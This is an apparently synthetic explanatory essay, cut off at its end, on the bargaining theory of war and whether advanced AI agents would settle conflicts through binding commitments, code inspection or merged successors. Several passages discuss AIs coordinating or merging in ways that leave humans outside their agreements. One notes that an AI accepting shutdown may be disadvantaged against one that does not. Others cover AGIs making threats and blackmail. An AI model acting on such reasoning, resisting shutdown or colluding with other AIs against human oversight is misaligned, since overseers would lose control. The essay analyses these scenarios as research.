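# Rationalist explanations of war and whether superior reasoning removes them

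## Why war between rational parties is a puzzle

A rationalist explanation of war accounts for why parties that reason without error and consider the losses from war still fight. Such explanations come from the bargaining theory of war, a body of work in political science and economics that treats fighting as one way of settling who gets what and negotiation as a less destructive way. Researchers first developed the theory for disputes between states and have since applied it to advanced AI, both to AI systems that may one day bargain and fight among themselves and to governments that compete over the technology. Whether parties that reason far better than people would still go to war has therefore become a more practical question.

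Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces the rationalist approach to war at least as far back as Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations. Its central question, why wars recur even though they are costly, comes from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Leaders might be irrational, and ignore the costs or misjudge where their actions will lead. They might enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or they might count every cost to their state and still end up fighting. Fearon considers only the last possibility, and finds that most of the arguments scholars had offered for it fail. They give reasons why fighting might look attractive, but they do not explain why two governments that both foresee the costs fail to agree beforehand on roughly what the war would decide.

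### Before and after the fact

Suppose two states fight over a province and one of them wins it. If the loser had simply handed the province over, the map would look the same and both states would still have everything the war destroyed. Fearon calls such a war inefficient *ex post*, or after the fact. This holds even if the winner is delighted with the result, and even if the losses were small, so long as both sides lost something by fighting and neither enjoys fighting for its own sake. Fearon argues that wars leaders wanted are therefore just as inefficient as wars nobody wanted, though historians often treat only the unwanted ones as a puzzle.

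The puzzle is less simple before a war, or *ex ante*, because nobody knows who will win. No government gives up a province merely because it might lose it, but the two sides can compare the gamble of war with a settlement that reflects their chances. War is puzzling only if there is a settlement that both sides prefer to the gamble, and Fearon shows that under fairly mild conditions there always is.

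### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, are in dispute over something valuable, such as territory. Let x be the share that A ends up with, from 0 to 1, so that B's share is 1 − x. Both states are risk-neutral, which means that they value a gamble at its average result. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and the winner takes the whole prize. War costs A cA and B cB. Both costs are positive and use the same scale as the prize, so a cost of 0.2 is as bad as losing a fifth of the prize.

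A's expected result from war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, which comes to p − cA. B's is 1 − p − cB. A therefore prefers any settlement that gives it more than p − cA. B prefers a settlement to war when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, and rearranging this gives x < p + cB. Both conditions hold for every x between

p − cA and p + cB.

This interval is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is cA + cB, unless an end would fall below 0 or above 1, in which case the range stops there. The width does not otherwise depend on p, so a stronger army moves the range in its owner's favour but does not close it.

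Fearon illustrates the result with two people who may keep $100 if they can agree on how to divide it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so neither should accept less than $30. Any division that gives both people more than $30 leaves them both better off than fighting. In whole dollars, either person's share can be anything from $31 to $69. The full range, from $30 to $70, is $40 wide, which is the sum of the two costs of fighting. In the notation above, p is 0.5, each cost is 0.2, and the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

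The costs of fighting count relative to the stakes. If the same fight were over $1,000, each side's minimum would be $480, and the range of acceptable deals would run only from $480 to $520. Deals would still exist, but they would be a small part of the splits the two might demand. Fearon notes that, conversely, cA and cB are large when two states have little to gain from beating each other, even if neither expects much damage.

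### Why the familiar answers fall short

The best-known explanation of war in the study of international relations is anarchy, the lack of any authority above states that could make and enforce law. The theorist Kenneth Waltz wrote that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it." Fearon accepts that anarchy matters, but the freedom to use force does not explain why anyone would choose it over a less damaging option. Nothing prevents the two people with the $100 from fighting either, yet each would lose $20 by doing so.

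The security dilemma, a related argument, has the same problem. One state arms to protect itself, and its neighbour feels less safe and attacks. The argument does not explain why the first state failed to offer terms if it foresaw the attack, or, if it miscalculated, why the two governments could not clear up the mistake by talking.

War can be profitable for both sides and still leave each worse off than a deal would. This is a problem for another common explanation, formalized by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, that war happens when both sides expect to profit from it. The explanation compares war with leaving things as they are, when it should compare war with the deals on offer. In *Causes of War*, a lecture for students of international relations, Slantchev (2005) imagines a territory worth $10 billion. A has a 65% chance of winning a war for it and would spend $2 billion fighting, while B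 has a 35% chance and would spend $1 billion. A expects to gain 0.65 × 10 − 2 = $4.5 billion from war, and B expects 0.35 × 10 − 1 = $2.5 billion. These are the least they would accept in a deal, and they add up to $7 billion, which leaves $3 billion to share. If they split that evenly, A gets $6 billion and B gets $4 billion, each $1.5 billion more than it expects from war.

### What the model assumes

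Fearon counts three substantive assumptions behind this result, and another, about who is doing the bargaining, runs through the whole article.

There must be one true probability that A would win, but the parties may not know it and may estimate it differently. If each of the two people with the $100 feels sure of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no division will satisfy both. Still, rational parties know that they cannot both be right, so they can conclude that an acceptable deal exists even if they cannot tell what it is.

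The parties must also not be risk-seeking, which means roughly that each likes half the prize for certain at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Risk aversion widens the range of settlements both prefer to war, and if both sides are risk-averse, the range exists even when fighting itself leaves neither worse off. A risk-seeking leader resembles a compulsive gambler, and Fearon doubts that many leaders have governed that way, with Hitler as a possible exception.

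The stakes have to be divisible, either directly or through side payments. States have often managed this, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Powell argues that even if the stakes can't be divided and neither side dislikes gambling, some peaceful agreements are better than war, since both sides would rather draw lots with the same odds of winning than fight.

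The last assumption is that each side is a unitary actor, a single decision-maker who bears the costs of its decisions. This seems the most fragile of the assumptions. A ruler may gain so much personally from war, in popularity or security of office, that the ruler's net cost is negative. If that net gain exceeds the other side's cost, cA + cB falls below zero and the bargaining range disappears. Fearon thinks such mechanisms are very important in practice, but he leaves them out to find which explanations of war remain without them.

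### Three causes

Explaining war when a bargaining range exists requires identifying what keeps the parties from finding a deal inside it or sticking to one. Fearon finds three logically sound explanations.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other side does not. Ignorance alone does not explain a war, because the informed side could share what it knows. But each side also wants good terms, which gives it reason to exaggerate its strength or, at times, to hide it. German leaders in 1914 could have asked London and St Petersburg what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, but they might not have been able to believe the answers. A side that has to guess may rationally demand more and accept some risk of war.

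In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when neither side is hiding anything from the other. Anarchy matters here specifically because no court will enforce the deal. The main examples are preventive war, which a side begins because it expects to be weaker later, and preemptive war, which a side begins to gain the advantage of striking first.

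An indivisible stake is a contested good that cannot be split. If a dispute has only two possible outcomes, both may lie outside the bargaining range. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War seemed to be of this kind, since it concerned which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon finds this explanation less compelling than the other two, because money or concessions on other issues can usually compensate the side that gives way. Powell goes further and treats indivisibility as a commitment problem.

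Powell and Slantchev later added the cost of peace to Fearon's list of causes. A state may find that maintaining the forces to deter an enemy year after year costs more than one war to remove the threat. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies Fearon's causes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of task. It adds miscoordination and, above all, incompatible commitments, which are binding demands by two sides that together exceed what there is to divide.

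### What "superior reasoning" could mean

None of these causes requires a mistake, and theorists build their models this way on purpose. Slantchev grants that anger and blunders help to start real wars, but a war caused by foolishness is easy to explain. If actors who analyse their situation perfectly still fight, then the cause is something more lasting than foolishness.

The parties in the model already reason as well as anyone can, so it is slightly odd to ask whether better reasoning would end war. This is true of machines as well as states. Clifton defines rational and intelligent agents as ones that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of their results, and still finds several ways they can end up in conflict that leaves all of them worse off. People who expect smarter parties to avoid war usually conflate reasoning in the strict sense, which is drawing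 better inferences, with three other capacities: gathering more information, proving what one knows, and making binding commitments.

Research on cooperation between AI systems makes similar distinctions. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) divides the relevant capabilities into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding covers both inference and information, while institutions are the surrounding rules that help parties cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) attributes bargaining failures under uncertainty to strategic incentives rather than a lack of capability. It presents the means to disclose and verify private information as something extra that designers might give AI agents.

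Better reasoners form more accurate beliefs and make better decisions from the same evidence. Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, holds that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should reach the same beliefs about it. If two general staffs study identical facts about weapons and tactics but reach different forecasts because the problem is too complicated for one of them, Fearon attributes the difference to bounded rationality, the limited ability of real minds to cope with complexity. He does not count this as a rationalist cause of war. Such disagreements may be common, and Fearon allows that they may matter more than military secrets when states disagree about their relative strength. Better reasoning would resolve them and so could well reduce the number of wars, but the wars it prevented would be ones that Fearon's theory does not try to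 explain.

Further reasoning does not always favour cooperation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives the example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the players know the number of rounds and can follow each other's reasoning all the way back from the last one, they betray each other from the start. Players who cannot follow it that far may cooperate for a while.

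Better reasoning cannot always make up for missing information. In the $100 example, suppose that fighting would cost the second person only $5, but the first person does not know this. The second person now values a fight at $45, and will refuse an offer of $35 that someone with a cost of $20 would have taken. The first person, however clever, cannot deduce the $5 figure unless something in the second person's behaviour reveals it, though a spy might discover it.

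The second person would like to announce the low cost and get a better offer, but someone with a cost of $20 would announce the same thing, so the first person has no reason to believe it. The second person lacks a means of verifiable disclosure, which is a way to reveal information that the other side can check and the sender cannot fake. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts games by Fearon and Powell to a high-stakes version of this problem. State A is approaching a decisive strategic advantage through powerful AI, a lead so large that no rival or coalition could constrain it. A knows whether it would use that lead to violate State B's sovereignty, but B does not know and may attack early out of fear. If A is restrained, it needs a way to show this, and greater intelligence on either side does not by itself provide one.

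The ability to bind oneself to a deal is a separate capacity, because two parties may know everything about each other, including that one of them will have good reason to break the deal next year. This ability can also come from outside the parties. Powell compares states with the parties to a contract dispute, who can avoid an expensive lawsuit by going to arbitration, provided that the ruling is binding. If the loser can ignore the ruling or go to court anyway, arbitration has little to offer. Two ordinary companies with a court to enforce their agreement can therefore make a bargain that two states without an enforcer cannot, however brilliant the states' leaders are.

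## The view that highly capable agents would settle instead of fighting

Some writers on advanced AI expect that highly capable agents could make binding agreements without a court. War is wasteful, they argue, and an agent that is very good at getting what it wants should not keep accepting that waste. If two agents cannot yet trust each other, both have a reason to look for a way to do so, and AI agents may have ways that people lack. Software might be able to give a rival a readable copy of itself and edit itself so that it can no longer break a promise, neither of which a person can do.

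### The exchange on LessWrong

*Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 thread on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long been interested in advanced AI, gives an unusually direct version of the argument. The opening post compares an AI that deals with another AI to an AI that rewrites itself. Each must ensure that another agent, either a rival or its own successor, will act in ways that serve its goals, and neither can fully predict an agent as complex as itself. A good theory of cooperation between AIs would therefore also explain how an AI can safely modify itself.

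One commenter doubted that such cooperation was possible. An agent can show a rival its source code, but the code might be fake, and the commenter thought that proving it genuine would get harder as both agents became more advanced. The commenter concluded that any two sufficiently advanced agents would go to war. Another participant replied that war wastes resources and happens only when the two sides disagree about who would win, in which case at least one of them is wrong. This participant argued that sufficiently rational agents would agree on the likely outcome and "trade resources in that proportion."

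This reminded a third participant of Fearon's article. The optimist had not addressed either commitment problems or private information. Superintelligence might or might not make binding commitments possible, but the third participant was more worried about private information, since AIs too would have reason to exaggerate their strength or their resolve (how much they are willing to suffer in war for what is at stake). The critic also questioned whether a superintelligence would be a single decision-maker, because one part of it might gain from a war that harmed another.

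The optimist suggested that the two AIs could agree on a procedure that predicts the war, such as a simulation or a real war over 1% of the universe, and bind themselves beforehand to accept the result. The critic suspected that agents who know too little about each other to bargain may also know too little to agree to the procedure. Another objection was that a side whose advantage is a hidden weapon cannot mention it without helping the other side prepare. A further objection was that a check both sides trusted might require so much access to each of them that they would have to build a joint AI before they could bargain. The optimist conceded that bargaining between AIs is very hard and poorly understood, but still expected AIs to find a way to serve their common interest.

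Much of the disagreement is about what "rational" means. The optimist held that sufficiently rational agents can bind themselves in advance, and that a way of thinking that predictably leads to worse results should not count as rational. Rational agents then have no commitment problems by definition. Whether real AI systems will be able to bind themselves is an open question, but game theorists have worked out what would follow if they could.

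### How a program can cooperate with its copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to the public. Both would rather both share than neither share, but each would most like to keep their own space private while the other shares. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table below gives example payoffs, with programmer A's listed first in each cell.

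| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A and B play once and simply choose an action, both defect. A gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 by defecting against a defector. The same goes for B, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2 by cooperating.

Now suppose that each side submits a program that can read the other's text before it acts. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects if they are not. If both sides submit this program, both programs cooperate and each side gets 2. If A submits anything else, the texts differ and B's program defects. A then gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both worse than 2. The same is true for B, so neither side can gain by changing its program alone, and the pair is called a program equilibrium.

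In the original game, A can defect without affecting what B does, but here A cannot prepare to defect without changing its program, and B's program responds to the change. The two sides can cooperate without goodwill or a future relationship, as long as each is sure that the program the other shows is the one that will act. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies the idea to model weights, company bylaws and constitutions as well as ordinary code. It also notes that the classical theory assumes full transparency, meaning that each program receives the other's exact text.

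Exact matching is also fragile. If B's programmer adds a single space, the two programs defect against each other. In episode 49 of AXRP (2026), an AI safety podcast, the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament of such programs in which many entrants used a looser test. Their programs cooperated with any program that contained a certain string meaning "I will cooperate with you". Filan doubts that this quite makes sense, and a program could include the string and still defect.

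*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) discusses a sturdier design. With a small probability, say 1%, the program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other side's program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, A's may simulate B's, which may simulate A's, but each step has a 1% chance of ending the chain. The chain always ends in cooperation, which every earlier step then copies. A program that always defects gains little against this design, since it meets cooperation only 1% of the time and averages 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02.

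Oesterheld proves that this simulating program can also form a cooperative equilibrium with a different kind of program, one that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Two developers' programs could therefore cooperate without having the same code. However, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), a close relative of the simulating program works poorly with more than two players, because it cannot run more than one simulation without risking an endless regress.

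AI can already read code well enough to play these games. The best language models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs.

### The commitment folk theorem

Tennenholtz's program is a conditional commitment, a binding promise to act in a given way if the other side has bound itself in a given way. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows how much such promises can achieve. Conditional promises can contradict each other. If two shops both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both promises, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. The paper avoids this problem by making each commitment respond to the other side's commitment, not to the resulting action. Each shop can respond to the other's printed advertisement, so every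 pair of advertisements leads to exactly one pair of prices.

The theorem applies to any two-player game with finitely many actions. A result is feasible if it is one of the game's outcomes or a lottery over them. What A can secure alone is the most it can get when B does everything possible to hold it down:

vA = min over B's strategies of (max over A's strategies of A's expected payoff).

B's figure, vB, works the same way. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a suitable set of conditional commitments, every feasible result that gives A at least vA and B at least vB on average is the outcome of some equilibrium. The commitments are voluntary, so either player can ignore them and play the original game. Game theorists had long known similar results, called folk theorems, for games that the same players repeat, where each can punish a cheat in a later round. Conditional commitments make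 punishment possible in a game played only once.

Some of these results require the two sides to share a source of randomness. Kalai and colleagues show why with a game in which each player can fight for a prize or give it up.

| | B fights | B relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **A relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each side can guarantee itself 2 by fighting, and no single outcome gives both more than that. A fair coin toss over who relinquishes would give each an average of 5, but neither side should trust a coin the other tosses. Instead, each side submits a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is below 0.5, B relinquishes, and otherwise A does. If either side picks its number at random, every result is equally likely whatever the other submits, so neither can rig the draw.

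Their commitments then bind A and B to the result. If B submits a different plan, A is committed to fighting, and B gets at most 2. Without shared randomness, the best they could do on equal terms is to each fight with probability 5/8. Each would then get 3.125 on average, because they would sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way.

The theorem fits the bargaining model closely. In the example of two people dividing $100, each can secure $30 by fighting, assuming the other can do nothing worse to them than fight. Any division that gives each person between $30 and $70 can therefore be an equilibrium. Commitment problems no longer rule out peace for parties that know each other's payoffs and can make these commitments. But Kalai and colleagues treat the commitments as mathematical constructs and leave open whether anything in real life works like them.

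### Inspecting copies and building a joint successor

AI agents might provide a real-life version of this. Clifton doubts that capability alone would prevent conflict but sees a reason for optimism here. An AGI could make copies of itself and let a rival inspect them until the rival was satisfied that it understood the AGI's commitments. The rival could read a copy's code or run the copy through mock crises, including some in which it would gain by breaking the deal. Governments can't offer each other anything like this. The method depends on the copy being faithful and the original staying the same after the inspection, so the LessWrong commenter's worry about fake code applies here too.

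Two AIs could avoid part of that problem by building a new AI together. The programmer Wei Dai proposed this in a 2008 mailing-list post, *trade or merge?*, which begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds the lasting expense of making managers and staff act in the owners' interest. Two AIs could also avoid that expense by creating a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their goals, then transferring everything they own to it. They would only have to check the new AI while they built it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

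LessWrong writers came to call such a merger a values handshake, or value handshake. In an illustration by the writer Scott Alexander, quoted on LessWrong's *values handshakes* page, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both know that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they replace themselves with a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. They waste nothing on weapons, and the successor can put each resource to whichever use suits it best.

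The weights in such a deal may not match the division of resources it produces. A successor that maximised 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks would make only paperclips if every resource suited both equally well. To get a 60–40 division, the AIs would have to write that split into the successor's goal, or draw lots with those odds.

The optimist in the LessWrong thread said the AIs would merge by bargaining over a design, building the new AI at a site that both can watch, gradually moving their resources to it, and shutting themselves down. Another participant pointed out that either side could cheat at the last step by staying on while the other shuts down. One reply was that an AI could devise a very secure process, and that people did not have to work it out themselves. That may be true, but it assumes that an AI could prevent the cheating, which is the point in dispute.

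*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes how rival AIs might put a settlement into practice. Three AIs divide space among themselves and design a fourth, Consensus-1, to carry out the treaty. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments hold the deal together by switching off about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and data centres then come back online gradually. Even at the end, the three AIs are only fairly certain that Consensus-1 has the goals they meant to give it. The scenario illustrates how much hardware and checking a settlement might need even when all the AIs want one, though it is not evidence that any of this would happen.

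An agreement between AIs would not necessarily be good for people. Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on sharing the protection of such laws. An AI that lets people shut it down might also be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put the first AI at a disadvantage.

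### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Peace is not the only equilibrium in these games. If B submits a program that always defects, A cannot get more than 1 from any program, so it is also an equilibrium for both to submit programs that always defect. Clifton notes more generally that rational agents can fail to coordinate on a peaceful equilibrium even when one exists. The folk theorem also assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs from war, although *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to agents that can reveal private information conditionally.

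There are usually many peaceful equilibria too, and the two sides rank them differently. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a property office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think it fairly likely that the two would manage this if they could talk first, even if nothing they said were binding. But the two would still disagree over price, and their commitments can clash if each side commits before it knows the other's commitment. If both people in the $100 example bind themselves to fight unless they get $60, they will fight, and each can expect $30.

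## The view that capability alone is not enough

If two people each commit to fight unless they get $60 out of $100, their ability to keep commitments doesn't prevent a fight. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) defend a more general version of this point. They grant that AGIs may become much better than people at keeping promises and proving what they know, but argue that an AGI could be capable enough to start a ruinous war without being capable enough to avoid it.

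Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, calls the opposing view the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". It holds that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. Clifton and colleagues do not claim to refute it. They expect the real disagreements to be about how likely and how large various conflicts are, and they start by working out which kinds are possible. Baumann's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that bargaining well is a separate skill that neither intelligence nor successful training guarantees.

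### The list of causes

Clifton calls a conflict costly if every agent would have preferred some other outcome. Some causes of costly conflict can operate even in equilibrium, when each agent knows the others' strategies, though not their private information, and responds as well as it can. These causes include commitment problems and private information that agents cannot disclose or have no incentive to disclose. An indivisible stake can also lead to war if the agents have no way to draw lots for it. Two countries that want the same holy site might agree to a lottery, but the loser would have no reason to give up the site unless something bound it to the result.

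Agents can also settle on a bad equilibrium when a better one exists. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. If each expects the other to hunt hares, neither gains by going after the stag. Clifton thinks highly capable agents are unlikely to get stuck like this, though accurate beliefs and good decisions do not rule it out.

Miscoordination happens outside equilibrium, when agents guess wrongly about each other's strategies. Suppose the two people with the $100 must each commit to demanding either $60 or $40 before seeing the other's demand. If one demands $60 and the other $40, both get what they asked for. If both demand $40, they share the leftover $20 and get $50 each. If both demand $60, they fight, which is worth $30 to each. Let q be the probability, in one person's estimate, that the other will demand $40. Then

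- demanding $60 is worth 60q + 30(1 − q)
- demanding $40 is worth 50q + 40(1 − q).

Demanding $60 is better for anyone who thinks the other person is even slightly more likely than not to be modest. If both people think this, both demand $60 and they fight, although neither is hiding any strength and both can keep their word.

Wanting to be fair does not remove the problem. Baumann points out that two agents may know each other's payoffs exactly and still use different standards of fairness. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for, about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A insists on the second standard and B on the first, their claims total 117 units, more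 than the 100 available.

Clifton also lists the possibility that an agent might submit a program that always defects because the agent fears an opponent that punishes conditional cooperators but leaves unconditional defectors alone. Clifton considers this implausible and includes it for completeness.

### Whether the list is complete

Clifton argues informally that the list covers every costly conflict between agents that maximise expected utility. Kalai and colleagues' folk theorem implies that if agents know everything about each other and still fight in every equilibrium, they lack either conditional commitments or a shared lottery.

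When agents have private information, an efficient equilibrium always exists if they can disclose that information on condition that the other side has bound itself to a particular agreement. Private information therefore makes war unavoidable only when they cannot do this. If they can and still fight, they have either chosen a worse equilibrium or failed to find the peaceful one.

The argument can account for some causes of war that it seems to omit. Powell and Slantchev's cost of peace, for example, can be classed as a commitment problem, because two states strained by the expense of deterrence would both gain from a binding promise to disarm.

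The list accounts less well for agents that see the world differently. Two AIs with different training might study the same facts about their forces and each feel sure of winning, and then no division of the $100 would satisfy both, even though neither has private information and both can commit to anything. Fearon's assumption that shared information leads to shared beliefs excludes this case, but Clifton requires only that agents maximise expected utility given their own beliefs, so the list needs either that assumption or another entry. Baumann counts incompatible models of the situation among the main obstacles to cooperation. The folk theorem that Clifton relies on also covers only two players, and wars often involve more.

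### Why the remedies might come too late

If AGIs could inspect each other and make binding commitments, many of the listed explanations for conflict would weaken. Clifton gives three reasons to doubt that they will be able to do so in time, or at all.

One obstacle is competition. Even if several AGIs that are opaque to each other could build more transparent successors, doing so might take time and resources that they could otherwise spend on gaining power. An AGI that pauses to do this may fall dangerously behind. They might all be better off if they all paused, but an agreement to pause requires the credibility that they have not yet built. Clifton thinks the pressure would be greatest early in a multipolar takeoff, when several AI systems are quickly becoming very powerful.

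The order in which AIs gain abilities may also matter. Early AGIs might be able to start a destructive war well before they can design complete successors, examine a rival's inner workings or reflect on their own thinking well enough to foresee conflicts. Until then, they might be little better than people at solving information and commitment problems.

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that AIs could go through a period of superhuman competence but poor commitment ability, until they rebuild themselves to be more transparent. Early writers on AI safety often imagined compact minds that another AI could read, but AI has advanced mostly by training large systems that, like brains, are hard to interpret. People at least share an evolutionary history that helps them judge each other's honesty, and AIs from separate training runs might lack such a shared background.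 Even a rebuilt AI might have secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand, which inspecting its code would not reveal.

Today's AI systems offer a modest parallel. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents working as teammates had trouble keeping commitments and anticipating each other's actions, even after sharing their plans. But those results date from January 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. They also concern partners who failed through incompetence, whereas rivals may have reasons to cheat.

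Clifton's remaining reason might apply to mature AGIs as well. What a very complex agent would fight for may depend on too many details for a short description to capture. A rival could then find out only by running expensive simulations of the agent in many situations, and would still have to check that it was simulating the real agent. Leskelä illustrates the difficulty with the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons remained mostly a mystery after years of attempts to emulate them. Even a feasible check is not worth buying if it costs more than the $40 in total that the two sides save by reaching a peaceful deal over the $100.

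### Why partial credibility can make things worse

Clifton argues that progress towards credible commitments does not always help, because an agent that can make its threats more credible may make more of them. He cites internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI, but a simple example shows how this could happen.

Suppose A can bind itself to do $40 of damage to any target that refuses to pay it $20. Carrying out the threat costs A $10. Some targets can verify that the threat is binding, and they pay. The rest think A is bluffing and refuse, so A has to carry it out. A cannot tell in advance which targets can verify the threat. If c is the share that can, A gains an average of 20c − 10(1 − c) = 30c − 10 dollars per target, so A profits only when c is above one third. The table shows the results for 100 possible targets.

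| Targets that can verify the threat | A's average result per threat | Threats A makes | Threats A carries out | Total damage and costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$4 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 50% | $5 | 100 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 90% | $17 | 100 | 10 | $500 |
| 100% | $20 | 100 | 0 | $0 |

Raising the share of targets who believe A's threats from 20% to 50% causes $2,500 of waste, because A starts making threats and half its targets do not believe them. If every target believes A, the waste disappears, but each target is still $20 poorer than when A made no threats.

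*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises a result by Kovařík and colleagues that agents able to simulate each other may be able to cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but that simulation can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AGI might rewrite its own goals to become better at promising and cooperating, and also at threats and blackmail.

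Better disclosure without better commitment can do harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI learns a defender's type and can announce it to a possible attacker. On average, the defender does worse than it would without the AI. The AI could prevent this by committing beforehand to stay silent, but once it knows the type, it has an incentive to speak.

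### Spite and a taste for risk

The agents discussed so far care only about their own results and are neutral about risk. Clifton uses the term "conflict-prone preferences" for desires that make fighting more attractive, such as spite. In the extreme case, an agent wants only to make another worse off, and no deal can please both. Clifton considers this unlikely, but milder spite still narrows the bargaining range.

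Suppose each person in the $100 example dislikes every dollar the other has half as much as they like a dollar of their own. Fighting leaves each with $30 on average, which is now worth 30 − 0.5 × 30 = $15. A person who accepts a share of x dollars leaves the other with 100 − x, so the deal is worth x − 0.5(100 − x). This exceeds $15 only when x is above about $43.33. The range shrinks from $30–$70 to roughly $43–$57. More generally, if both sides weigh the other's results by a factor s, the width of the range is

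(cA + cB) × (1 − s) / (1 + s),

which reaches zero when s is 1. A narrower range leaves more room for a bluff or a wrong guess to end in war.

A taste for risk can leave no fixed division that both people prefer to fighting. Suppose each person starts with $20, a fight leaves them with either $100 or nothing, and they value an amount of money by its square. The fight is then worth as much to them as having $70.71 for certain. Each would want at least $50.71 of the $100 to give it up, so together they would need $101.42, which is more than there is to share. Both would still prefer a coin toss for the $100, because they would keep their $20 either way, but they would need a way to commit to accepting the result.

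Training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest relative to its rivals, an agent that gives up 2 points to make a rival lose 5 gains 3 points on that rival. AI systems might also learn vengefulness, or a habit of seeing every dispute as zero-sum, from human data. Greater capability would not by itself remove these preferences, and it could make an agent better at acting on them.

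### What the optimists can answer

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* separates failures between agents with the same goal from failures between agents with different goals. General progress in communication and reasoning will probably fix most failures of the first kind. Where goals differ, more capable agents may reach worse outcomes, because their own interests are still in tension with the common interest. The report compares AI systems that overcome human cooperation problems to adults who can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves. It also grants that AI could help settle disputes by searching through more possible deals, monitoring agreements and mediating. Clifton is one of its authors, so the report is not independent support for Clifton's view.

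Optimists can accept much of this and still expect peace in the long run, since competition and missing abilities are mainly problems of the early period. For that period, they can also look to outside help, such as the arbitrator Leskelä describes, a much more powerful system that several AIs build together while each checks that no other biases it. The arbitrator would only judge whether commitments are sincere, and the AIs might need it only until they had made their most valuable agreements. But it could require more resources than the agreements are worth, and nobody knows how much more capable than the AIs it would have to be. On a smaller scale, *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) develops ways for language-model agents to negotiate their own contracts and tests these methods in a bargaining task.

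Targets could also make A's threats unprofitable by binding themselves never to give in, provided that A learns of this before it commits to a threat.

Clifton suggests layers of conditional commitments for handling incompatible demands. If two agents' demands are incompatible, they move to a second bargaining procedure, and if their demands are incompatible there too, they move to a third. Safe Pareto improvements, which change the rules of a conflict so that no side ends up worse off, are a similar safeguard. But both agents have to adopt such a fallback before they reach incompatible demands, and an AGI racing its rivals may commit to a demand before it has thought of a fallback.

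## The view that advanced AI makes the causes of war worse

Clifton worries mainly that AGIs may become able to fight before they become able to make peace. Other writers argue that advanced AI would make the causes of war worse. They apply the bargaining theory to rivalry between states that compete to build AI, and to rivalry between humanity and AI systems with conflicting goals. In both cases, one side's strength is hard to measure and may soon grow so much that the other side has little reason to trust its promises.

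### What rival states can see

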